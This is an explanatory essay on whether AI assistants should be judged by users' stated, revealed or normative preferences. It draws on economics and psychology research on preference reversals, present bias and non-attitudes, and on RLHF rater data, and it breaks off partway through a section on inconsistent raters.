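# Stated and Revealed Preferences as Standards for Judging an AI Assistant

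## What does it mean to judge an assistant by its users' preferences?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. Developers can check whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs, but most requests have no known result to grade against. For advice, conversation or comments on someone's writing, developers and researchers usually judge the assistant by what its users want. They can find that out by asking users or by watching what they choose. These two kinds of evidence sometimes disagree, so an assistant can do well by one and badly by the other.

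Suppose a novelist has finished a draft and hopes to send it to literary agents. She gives it to two versions of an assistant and asks each for frank criticism. One replies, accurately, that the middle third drags and that the narrator's brother drops out of the plot without explanation. The other replies that the prose is beautiful and the book nearly ready. She gives the praising reply a thumbs-up and leaves the frank one unmarked.

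Only the frank version passes if we judge by what she said she wanted, and only the praising version passes if we judge by what she clicked. If we judge by what would serve her, the result depends on facts that appear in neither her request nor her click. The frank version passes if she wants the book published and an agent would turn it down for exactly these faults. The case is less clear if she is close to giving up writing and a hard reply would make her quit.

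### Stated, revealed and normative preferences

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, in a survey, a setting, an instruction or an answer to a question. A *revealed preference* is what a person's choices among available options imply that they want. The two differ in how a researcher gets the evidence. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes stated preferences as those elicited by direct questions and revealed preferences as those inferred from actions. Both methods give only indirect evidence of what a person wants, so either the novelist's request or her thumbs-up could mislead.

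A *normative preference* is what would serve a person's actual interests by their own standards, whatever they say or choose. The term comes from economics. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines normative preferences as those that represent a person's true interests, and notes that economists usually assume they are the same as revealed preferences. The assumption is sometimes harmless, as in the paper's example of a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. Nobody has grounds to say that she really wanted vanilla.

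These definitions leave some room for argument. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes a user's instructions from the intentions behind them. The novelist asked the assistant to be frank, presumably because she wanted criticism she could use, so a reply that merely insulted the book would follow her instruction but not her intention. Gabriel also distinguishes what a person would want if rational and informed from what is objectively good for that person. The phrase "by their own lights" puts normative preference nearer to the informed wish, because it makes the standard her own ambitions for the book rather than someone else's theory of the good life for writers.

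### Why economists turned to choices

Early economists explained purchases by the satisfaction, or utility, that goods gave the buyer, but nobody could measure it. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled that the theory had become circular by the mid-1930s. Economists of the Austrian school held that people act to maximise their utility. When challenged to define utility, they answered that people would not have behaved as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction, which reduced the theory to the claim that "people do what they do".

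Samuelson's solution, published in 1938, was to start from purchases, which anyone can record, and ask what pattern of purchases would prove the theory wrong. The theory fails if purchases violate a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a person who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available.

A shopper can violate the consistency condition in just two trips. Suppose coffee costs $2 a packet and tea $1, and she buys three packets of coffee and one of tea for $7. She could have bought one coffee and three teas for $5. The next week the prices swap, and she buys one coffee and three teas for $7, although her first basket would now have cost only $5. No fixed ranking that puts one basket above the other explains both trips. If a person's choices from every possible menu satisfy the condition, economists can prove that they all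 follow from a complete ranking without cycles.

Statements about inner satisfaction allowed no comparable test, because no observation could contradict them. Choices also require giving something up. A shopper who takes the coffee, for example, pays for it and goes without the tea.

Samuelson at first wanted to define preference as choice, with no reference to the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists did not adopt this definition, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued against it at length. Hausman (2012) treats it as one of the main rival accounts of what a preference is. Economists nevertheless continued to infer preferences from behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that AI researchers who try to learn human preferences from behaviour draw on this tradition and often take its theory of rational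 choice for granted.

The condition has two limits that matter for assistants. It tests whether choices are consistent, and consistent choices can still be bad. Beshears and colleagues describe a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. She could do so every year without breaking Samuelson's rule. Yet in surveys workers on average rate their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice may reflect confusion about risk as much as a taste for it. The condition is also hard to apply to an assistant's replies because the novelist, unlike a shopper who chooses between coffee and tea every week, will probably never again face the same two replies to the same draft.

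### How developers turn feedback into training

Developers use feedback from people both to score assistants and to build them. The classic method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains an assistant to produce responses that people are likely to prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets it out in three steps:

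1. Developers train a language model that can follow users' requests.
2. They collect human judgments of its responses, and use them to train a second model, the *preference model* (or reward model), which predicts what people will prefer.
3. They adjust the assistant so that its responses get higher scores from the preference model.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that in the third step, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to where it started. RLHF is no longer the whole of training. Lambert treats it as one component, alongside training on worked examples and on tasks that a computer can check. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers now often use synthetic data generated from written specifications of how a model should behave, but that human feedback still plays a central role.

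Most of the human judgments are *pairwise choices*: a person sees two responses to one request and marks the better. The data set holds the request, the two responses, the mark and often the time. It usually holds no reason for the mark. The preference model has to turn such marks into a numerical score, or reward, for each response, and the usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

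P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. Suppose A is the praising reply, with a reward of 1.5, and B is the frank one, with a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so under the model the probability that people pick the praise is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Training works in the opposite direction, estimating the rewards from people's choices. If people pick the praise three times out of four, the difference in rewards that fits is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

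The prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so rewards of 11.5 and 10.5 would still give 73 in 100. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), states that pairwise comparisons can identify only differences in reward. A high score therefore means that people would probably pick this response over the others on offer. The formula would fit just as well if both replies to the novelist were poor, and it has no term for her interests. If most people who compare such replies pick the praise, the third step of training pushes the assistant towards praise.

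In much RLHF, however, the person choosing between replies is a hired rater, and the draft is someone else's. A rater who reads the words "frank criticism" in the request may choose the frank reply because it does what the writer asked, and the rater isn't hurt by the criticism. The novelist can therefore click on one reply while the rater chooses the other, although both choices go into the data as preferences.

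### Reports, acts and stakes

Pairwise choices are one of several signals of what users prefer. Users can click a thumbs up or thumbs down under a reply, and researchers ask people to rate replies on a numerical scale. Surveys collect opinions about what an assistant should be like. Many products let users write custom instructions about how they want to be answered, which the assistant receives with each new conversation. Companies can also count how often people come back and how many keep paying.

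For each signal of users' preferences, it helps to ask whether it is a report of what someone wants or an act, whether it concerns one response or assistants in general, and whether the user bears the consequences.

| Signal | Report or act? | What it concerns | Does the user bear the consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of priorities | Report | Assistants in general | No |
| Custom instruction or setting | Report | All later replies from one assistant | Yes, in every later conversation |
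| Request within a conversation | Report | Usually one response | Yes, the user gets the reply |
| Rating on a scale | Mixed: a reported verdict on something just read | One response | Little or none |
| Thumbs up or down | Mixed: a click that reports a verdict | One response | Little: the user already has the reply |
| Pairwise choice by a hired rater | Mixed: a choice, made in order to report a judgment | Two responses to one request | No, the rater will use neither |
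| Return visit | Act | One assistant as a whole | Yes, in time |
| Subscription | Act | One assistant as a whole | Yes, in money |

The cases at either end of the table are easy to classify. An answer to a survey is a stated preference, and a subscription is a revealed one. But a stated preference can also have consequences for the person who states it. A user who writes "never soften criticism" in a custom instruction is stating a preference, and will then receive unsoftened criticism from the assistant.

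Thumbs, ratings and pairwise choices fall between stated and revealed preferences. The novelist's thumbs-up resembles a choice because it is something she did about a reply in front of her. But it also resembles an answer to the question "did you like this?", because she gave up nothing by clicking it and it didn't change the reply she had already read. A thumb may not be a choice among options at all, since a user can give one to every reply or to none. A pairwise choice is between two replies, but the hired rater who makes it gives up nothing by picking the worse one.

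Writers therefore classify these signals differently. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, asked 1,396 people to score the importance of attributes such as factuality and creativity from 0 to 100, and then to rate actual responses from 1 to 100. They call the importance scores stated preferences and the response ratings revealed preferences. In both tasks, people chose a number on a scale, and their choice had no consequences for them. The tasks differ in whether people were judging AI responses in general or a particular response.

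Economists tend to look for choices that have stakes. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had people choose between pairs of lotteries and also write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Both could affect a cash bonus. Ellis and Huang note that other studies have collected the two kinds of preference without incentives, but still use the word "revealed" for those studies. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which concerns the preferences of AI models themselves, is stricter. It criticizes an earlier study for using the label when its models faced no consequences from their choices, and it has its own models carry out the tasks they pick. By that rule, the novelist's thumbs-up would not count as a revealed preference.

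*Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, a laboratory study of human choice, uses "revealed" more broadly, for any preference inferred from observable choice, regardless of where the preference came from. That usage would include pairwise choices, and also thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings if the definition is stretched somewhat. By contrast, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare raters' judgments to answers in opinion surveys, which people sometimes give without holding any opinion.

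It is reasonable to call thumbs ratings and pairwise choices revealed preferences, since people make them in response to actual replies. But they are weaker evidence than a purchase because the person has nothing at stake, and that matters more than what we call them. The form of the question can matter too. People sometimes pick A over B when choosing between them but score B higher when rating them, which psychologists call a preference reversal.

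### What a reference standard does

Any test of an assistant needs a *reference standard*, the measure that the tester treats as the right answer. In arithmetic, it is the correct sum. For the novelist's draft, the tester could use what the novelist said, what she clicked or what would serve her, and which version passes depends on that choice.

Ellis and Huang's experiment shows how much the choice of standard determines in advance. They gave one AI agent a person's 13 earlier lottery choices and another the person's written instructions, then scored each agent by how many of the person's own choices in 13 new problems it predicted. That is sensible when the question is which input predicts choices better, but it means that the instructions counted only as a forecast of behaviour. If someone wrote "always take the safe option" and then gambled, an agent that followed the instruction exactly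 would lose marks, even though it would score perfectly if judged against the instruction itself.

In RLHF the reference standard is easier to overlook because developers don't compare the assistant with it directly. They score the assistant with a preference model, and they check the preference model by how well it predicts human judgments. This process includes no check on the judgments themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a developer who relies on it assumes that each rater has a preference about the responses, that the task captures that preference, and that combining the answers of raters who disagree recovers the true signal.

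A report that "users prefer the new version 60 to 40" is incomplete. If the figure comes from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or pairwise choices, it measures which replies people liked when they read them, and the novelist's click would count towards the 60. Someone who wanted to know whether the new version gives frank criticism when users ask for it would have to score the same replies again, this time on whether they did what users requested.

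## Why do people choose against what they say?

The most familiar explanation is that stating a preference doesn't commit people to acting on it. Someone who says in a survey that she would pay $50 a year to protect a wetland won't have to pay it, so she has little reason to work out whether she could afford it and some reason to sound generous. Economists measure the error by comparing what some people say they would pay with what others pay when the money is real. They call the difference *hypothetical bias*.

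List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Procedures Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experiments comparing hypothetical with actual payments and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual payment of only 1.35 across 28 studies, although a few studies had far larger ratios.

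People contradict themselves even when money is at stake in both answers, and even when both answers are choices. The lack of consequences for what people say is therefore not the only cause, and the problem would not be fully solved by attaching consequences to their answers, or by ignoring the answers and watching what they choose.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The best-known case comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed students pairs of bets. Each pair set a safe bet, very likely to win a small sum, against a long shot that offered more money at worse odds. In one pair the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values, meaning the average result per play over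 many plays, differ by a cent:

Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The 173 students in the first experiment saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student who prefers the safe bet should want more money to part with it. Yet 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was much less common, and 144 students never priced the safe bet higher after choosing the long shot.

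Indifference between the bets doesn't explain this. The students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they picked, from 1 for "slight" to 4 for "very strong". The average was 2.94, and the ratings were just as high when a student's prices later contradicted the choice.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to a difference between the two tasks. A price is a sum of money, so students who had to name one started from the amount they could win and adjusted it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. This hardly matters for the safe bet, because its $4 prize is close to what the bet is worth, but the long shot's $16 prize is far above its value. On average the students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value and the safe bets a few cents below. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and people can compare odds with odds and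 losses with losses.

A follow-up with 49 pairs of bets supported this account. People chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The losses did not affect their prices in this way. A bigger prize on the long shot made people more likely to price it above the safe bet, but no more likely to choose it. People priced each bet by naming the most they would pay to play it, which brought prices down and made reversals less common. Even so, 46 of 66 people reversed more often in the predicted direction than in the other.

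Nobody played a bet in those two experiments, so the answers might not have shown what people would do with money at stake. For a third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic took 14 students one at a time, let a roulette wheel decide the bets and paid out the winnings. They also gave each student a reason to name his true price for a bet. Once he had named a price, the wheel produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise he played it. An inflated price could not raise the offer and could only make him miss offers he would rather have taken.

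Each student chose between the bets and priced them three times, with a reminder of his earlier answers before the final round. Six of the 14 still priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet, and another five did so some of the time.

The experimenter then tried to talk these eleven students out of their inconsistent answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. The others heard how a trader could exploit them. Suppose a student values the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. The trader sells him the long shot for $7, swaps it for the safe bet, which he likes better, and buys that back for $4. The student is $3 poorer and owns no bet, and the trader can start again. Three students then changed their answers. The other two insisted that their original answers showed how they really felt. One student explained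 that choosing and bidding "gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

Fourteen people is a small sample, and economists had reason to doubt a result that threatened their theory of choice. David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979 with stronger incentives and stricter controls, which they expected to remove or at least shrink the effect, but it persisted. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) report in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* that many later experiments have easily reproduced the effect and that eliminating it takes some effort.

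### Do the prices mislead, or do the choices run in a circle?

A reversal could happen in two ways. The person's prices may fail to match her choices, or her choices may themselves be circular, so that she prefers the long shot to some sum of money, that sum to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. In the circular case, her prices would be accurate reports of odd preferences. Some theories of choice allow for this, such as regret theory, in which a person gives extra weight to large differences between what she gets and what she could have had, and so can have circular preferences without making an error.

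In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) distinguished between the possible explanations by adding a sure sum between the two prices. Suppose a woman is offered a safe bet with a 70% chance of £15 and a long shot with a 30% chance of £40. She chooses the safe bet but prices it at £8 and the long shot at £14. She then chooses between each bet and a sure £10.

| £10 or the long shot? | £10 or the safe bet? | What explains her reversal |
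|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £10 | Her choices run in a circle |
| £10 | £10 | She priced the long shot too high |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She priced the safe bet too low |
| £10 | Safe bet | Both prices were off |

They concluded that most of the effect came from pricing the long shot too high, and some from pricing the safe bet too low. Circular choices accounted for perhaps 5% to 10%.

Loomes and Pogrebna point out two weaknesses in this diagnosis. Participants were paid according to which bet they had priced higher, so they had no incentive to get the amounts right. Testing only one sure sum can also miss a circle that would have appeared at another. Calling a price "too high" also assumes that the person's choices are the correct standard for judging her prices. Loomes and Pogrebna use choices as their baseline because most formal theories of decision start from choices between two options,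 but they say they are agnostic about which answer shows a person's "true" preference.

### Are reversals only noise?

People often give different answers when they face the same question twice. If both their stated prices and their choices vary this way, some contradictions will appear by chance. The reversals go much more often in one direction than the other, but this doesn't rule out chance, because Loomes and Pogrebna show that random variation can also be lopsided.

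They imagine 100 people who are evenly torn between the two bets and who, on average, value both at the same sure sum. Their answers about the long shot are more variable. Now the experimenter offers a somewhat larger sure sum. Each person has a 27% chance of still picking the long shot over the money, but only a 7% chance of picking the safe bet over it. The chance that someone picks the long shot over the money, the money over the safe bet and the safe bet over the long shot is therefore:

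0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 ≈ 0.126

The chance of the opposite circle is 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5, or about 0.026. About twelve or thirteen people will seem to have the circular preferences that would explain the classic reversal, and two or three will seem to have the opposite kind, even though nobody in the group has circular preferences.

Lichtenstein and Slovic had already tested a simple version of the objection. They assumed that a person is as likely to favour the safe bet when pricing as when choosing, and sometimes reports the opposite of what she favours. If p is the probability that she truly favours the safe bet, then p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. To fit their three experiments, p(1 − p) would have had to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so errors of this kind alone could not have produced the results. Their model was fairly rigid, however, and a looser account of noise might still do better.

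Loomes and Pogrebna answered that by asking the same people the same questions many times. Their second experiment gave 184 people two bets, a safe bet with an 80% chance of £12 and a long shot with a 25% chance of £50. People chose directly between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and sure sums from £4 to £11, four times for each sum, which let the researchers infer each bet's value to them from choices alone. Finally, they stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider to the sum they thought was as good as the bet. The slider always started at zero, and the instructions did not mention buying, selling or price. Both the choices and the stated values could determine what people were paid.

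When the values came from choices, only 13 of the 184 people reversed, 12 of them in the classic direction. When the same people stated the values directly, 118 reversed, all but one in the classic direction. The researchers used the median of each person's four stated values, which should have removed most of the effect if random error were responsible.

Many of the reversals were also too large to look like slips. Of the 184 people, 85 chose the safe bet all eight times, even though each gave the long shot a median value above £12, the most the safe bet could pay. The average stated value of the long shot was £18.32, compared with £6.55 when inferred from choices. For the safe bet, the figures were £8.87 and £8.18. Loomes and Pogrebna disagree with the 1990 diagnosis on this point, because people overvalued both bets, though the long shot by far more.

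The stated values were also consistent. People who valued one long shot highly tended to value another highly, with a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The correlation between a person's stated value for the long shot and the value inferred from her choices was only 0.165. Noise therefore explains some of the apparent circles in people's choices, but not why the choices of people who are fairly consistent in both tasks don't match their stated values.

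The advice to trust deeds over words is hard to apply here, because a participant who chose the safe bet eight times and set the slider at £18 for the long shot had money at stake in both tasks. Calling the slider "words" and the choices "deeds" wouldn't explain why one should count for more. Someone who wants to use choices as the standard needs another argument, for example that they resemble decisions the person will actually face.

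Public agencies face the same problem when they use surveys to value safety or clean air. If people's stated values and their choices would rank two projects in opposite orders, a more realistic survey may reduce hypothetical bias without resolving the conflict. Loomes and Pogrebna discuss one alternative, which is to ask each member of a very large sample to choose just once between the good and a single sum of money.

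Pairwise choices and ratings, which AI developers collect, are also different methods, but the gambling results don't show that these two will conflict. In earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness followed the odds, as choices did. Prices may differ from choices more because people have to name a sum of money than because they judge each bet separately. The gambling results do fit the broader idea of a *constructed preference*, which a person forms while answering and which the question therefore helps to shape.

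### When doing nothing counts as a choice

Retirement saving removes the pricing task altogether. American employers commonly offer a savings plan known as a 401(k), and each employee is either in it or not. In a set of lecture slides, Laibson (2010), in *Revealed Preferences, Normative Preferences and Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives enrolment rates for a typical firm after a year of employment, under four ways of asking:

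| How the firm asks | Share enrolled |
|---|---|
| Employees are out unless they sign up | 40% |
| Employees are out, but can join by ticking a box on a simplified form | 50% |
| Employees believe they must answer yes or no | 70% |
| Employees are in unless they opt out | 90% |

The table is a composite, not the result of one experiment, so the exact gaps deserve less weight than the pattern. Employees can join or stay out under all four arrangements, but an economist who inferred their preferences from enrolment would conclude that most people at one firm don't want the plan and nearly everyone at another does. Laibson counts all four rates as revealed preferences and asks which one is the normative preference, a question that enrolment alone can't answer.

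In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied the yes-or-no arrangement more closely at a company that gave new employees 30 days to return a form either declining the plan or choosing how much to save. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up themselves. After three months, savings rates had reached a pattern that would have taken three years under the usual procedure. The study compared people hired at different times, not randomly assigned groups, but the size and speed of the difference make it hard to attribute to who was hired.

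Many employees who had not signed up to save seem to have been putting it off rather than refusing. Carroll and colleagues explain the delay with a model in which leaving the default takes more effort on some days than others, so it makes sense to wait for an easier day. But if people give extra weight to the present, filling in the form will seem a nuisance every day, and they will put it off for longer than they would want to. In such cases, an economist may record a choice against saving when the employee never got round to deciding.

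Similar caution applies to an AI assistant's settings. A user who has never changed them may like them, or may never have opened the menu.

### Choosing for tonight and choosing for next week

This extra weight on the present is called *present bias*, and it can make a person's choices conflict even when all of them are deliberate. *Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) tested this with films. People chose from a list of 24 that ranged from light entertainment such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral* to demanding works such as *Schindler's List*. When choosing for the same evening, 66% picked a light film, compared with 37% when choosing for a week later and 29% for two weeks later.

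Laibson's slides give the usual way to model this. A person counts what she gets now at full value and multiplies the value of anything she gets later by a number β, which is below 1 if she is present-biased. The full model also discounts the future gradually, but this makes little difference over a week or two. Suppose a light film gives 6 units of enjoyment on the night and nothing afterwards, while a demanding film gives 2 on the night and 6 later, when she is glad to have seen it. Let β be 0.5.

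| | Light film | Demanding film |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing for tonight | 6 | 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 |
| Choosing for next week | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × (2 + 6) = 4 |

Offered the same two films, a viewer chooses the light one for tonight but the demanding one for next week. When both films are a week away, β, the extra discount on benefits that aren't immediate, reduces all their benefits by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect her choice. When next week arrives, the light film's pleasures are immediate and count in full again.

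Some people in the experiment chose all their films at once, while others chose each on the day. Read and colleagues expected people who pick several things together to go for variety, so someone picking three films at once might add a serious one for that reason alone. The people who chose everything at once did pick more varied films, as well as more demanding ones, so delay may not account for the whole shift. In a second experiment, with lottery tickets, people who chose in advance likewise took fewer instant-win tickets and more tickets for a later prize draw.

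In both experiments people made real choices, so the conflict was between what they chose ahead of time and what they chose on the spot. Much of what people say they want is like a choice made ahead of time. The novelist asked for frank criticism before she had any to read, but clicked on the praise when she had both replies in front of her. Present bias is one possible explanation, although no experiment with films can show that it is the right one for her.

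Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for present bias outside the laboratory, in four months of records from an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. The 4,474 customers in the study paid a flat monthly fee, held up to three films at a time and paid no late fees. They ordered films for the future but decided each evening which of the discs at home to watch. Volunteers in the United States had rated each film on the extent to which people feel they should watch it or want to watch it.

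Customers kept the "should" films longer. When they rented a "should" film before a less worthy one, they were also slightly more likely to return the two in reverse order (an increase of 1.3% from a baseline of 12%). They might have had a sensible reason to hold on to a documentary, such as waiting for a free evening, but the same customers kept "should" films for less and less extra time as they gained experience with the service. Milkman and colleagues reason that people would have had no cause to drop a habit that served them well, and suggest that customers were learning about their own present bias.

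## Do people have settled preferences about AI answers?

Scoring an assistant by what people say or choose assumes that they have preferences before anyone asks. If they do, a bad question or a hasty click may give a false picture of those preferences, and a better method could recover them. But people may instead form a preference in response to the question, or answer without having any opinion. If they have no opinion, their words and choices don't reveal a preference for the assistant to match.

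### Preferences that form while people answer

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed the research that grew out of the experiments on choosing and pricing bets. He argued that when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people construct their preferences instead of reading them off a "master list".

Slovic reports that people often favour one option when choosing between two, but the other when giving each a price or a score. He contrasts this with weighing, where a pan balance and a sliding scale will put two objects in the same order. In one experiment he describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less for each life saved. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by those values, only 4% would have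 chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people look for a reason they can defend when choosing, such as saving lives, but have to trade lives against money when filling in a number.

Slovic's description of a complex and unfamiliar decision fits a novelist comparing two critiques of her first book, but not a programmer choosing between code that runs and code that crashes. Slovic also notes that economists eventually eliminated the reversals between bets in experimental markets where people faced the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. People who judge AI replies seldom have any such repetition, feedback or penalties to help them form a settled view.

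### Answers with no opinion behind them

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse used surveys in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side as they had the time before, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

Converse proposed that the public divides into people whose opinion on an issue never changes and people who have none and answer at random. If that were exactly right, 13 in 20 people choosing the same side twice would mean that 6 had a settled opinion and 14 were guessing, since half of the 14 would repeat their answer by chance.

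Converse could test the idea because the surveys covered three dates. If opinions had drifted gradually, people's second answers should have predicted their third better than their first did. In general, the first answers predicted the third just as well. The two-group model fitted the data almost perfectly on a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse accepted that a small number of people had really changed their minds. Researchers call answers with no opinion behind them *non-attitudes*.

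Several political scientists replied that people had opinions but the questions measured them badly. Converse could partly answer this, because people who had shown an interest in the issue without prompting gave much steadier responses to the same questions. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviewed the dispute and doubted that the public divides so sharply into people with opinions and people without, because opinions can also be weak or confused. But he agreed that surveys conceal many non-attitudes. Offering "don't know" as an explicit answer typically raises the share who pick it by 20 to 25 percentage points. Some people evidently give an opinion because the question seems to require one, and a rater who must pick one of two AI replies is in the same position.

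### Rating replies and ranking them

In an early test with AI replies, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two common ways of collecting feedback. It used 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small model now long out of date. One group of 13 online workers scored each reply by itself from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the two replies together and picked the better one or called them equal.

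The researchers combined the answers of three workers for each item and turned the scores into rankings. A reply scored 5 beats one scored 4, and equal scores are a tie. They counted a pair as consistent if this ranking matched the verdict of the workers who compared the replies directly. The table gives the share of pairs with each combination of verdicts.

| | Direct comparison: tie | Direct comparison: reply 1 | Direct comparison: reply 2 |
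|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Scores: reply 1** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Scores: reply 2** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave the same verdict on 40.6% of pairs and different verdicts on about 59%. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same totals would still match on about 33%. In most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners for 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

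Different people did the scoring and the comparing, so these are not preference reversals in the strict sense. Workers doing the same task also disagreed with one another. A worker's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. Much of the 59% may therefore reflect differences between people rather than changes of mind. The inconsistent pairs also tended to have closer scores, so many of them may have been near ties.

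The method of asking nevertheless affected which assistant looked better. Bansal and colleagues used judgments from the AI model GPT-3.5 to train one preference model on scores and another on comparisons, then had each pick the best of 64 replies from Alpaca. They measured how often the chosen replies beat those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared replies, the model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored replies, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively.

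### Swapping people's choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people would notice if someone reversed their choice. The method comes from an experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and then received the one they had rejected. Participants in that experiment noticed only 13% of the swaps, a failure psychologists call *choice blindness*.

Wu recruited 50 online workers, who each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After some choices, Wu showed them one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of the 20 trials, this was the reply they had rejected. Workers missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One worker had picked a reply explaining that the name "morning star" for Lucifer comes from the planet Venus. Wu then showed the worker a reply that called Lucifer itself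 a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

The figure is striking, but it measures whether people remember and defend a choice, not whether they had a preference when they made it. The second page had no label and did not show the two replies side by side, so workers had to recognise one unfamiliar text from memory. Their written reasons also suggest that many of them did remember something:

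| What the worker wrote after a swap | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out that this was not the reply they chose | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the reply they originally chose | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped reply | 21% |
| Gave only general praise | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, workers missed the swap but gave reasons that matched their original choice. Language models sorted the reasons into these groups, with some manual checking, so the exact shares are uncertain. Some workers may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps by the end. A more direct test would have shown workers the same pairs again and asked them to choose again. Wu leaves this to future work.

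The 91% also doesn't mean that 91% of training labels are wrong, because in ordinary RLHF the data set records the original choice and nobody swaps it. To find out how much damage unreliable labels would do, Wu reversed random shares of the labels in a public data set of about 160,000 comparisons and trained preference models on the result. Wu then measured the average gap between the scores that a model gave to preferred and rejected replies. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this gap for a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it for a model with 2 billion required reversing 32.6%.

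Developers could easily miss the damage, because they usually check how often a preference model scores the preferred reply higher. For the smaller model, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. The Bradley–Terry formula shows why. Suppose again that people pick the praising reply to the novelist 75% of the time, a gap of about 1.1. If someone reverses a random 20% of the labels, the share that favours praise becomes

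0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

and the gap falls to about 0.62. Praise still scores higher, so a check that looks only at which reply wins would find nothing wrong.

Labeling errors did much more harm on close calls. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two replies had the closest scores, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the widest gaps led to disagreement on 23%. People are probably less reliable on close calls, but this experiment exaggerates the effect because Wu reversed every one of those labels. Raters with no preference would pick at random and get about half of them right.

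### Removing inconsistent raters

Random errors tend to cancel out when developers collect enough judgments, unless unreliable raters lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of such a lean in PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100.

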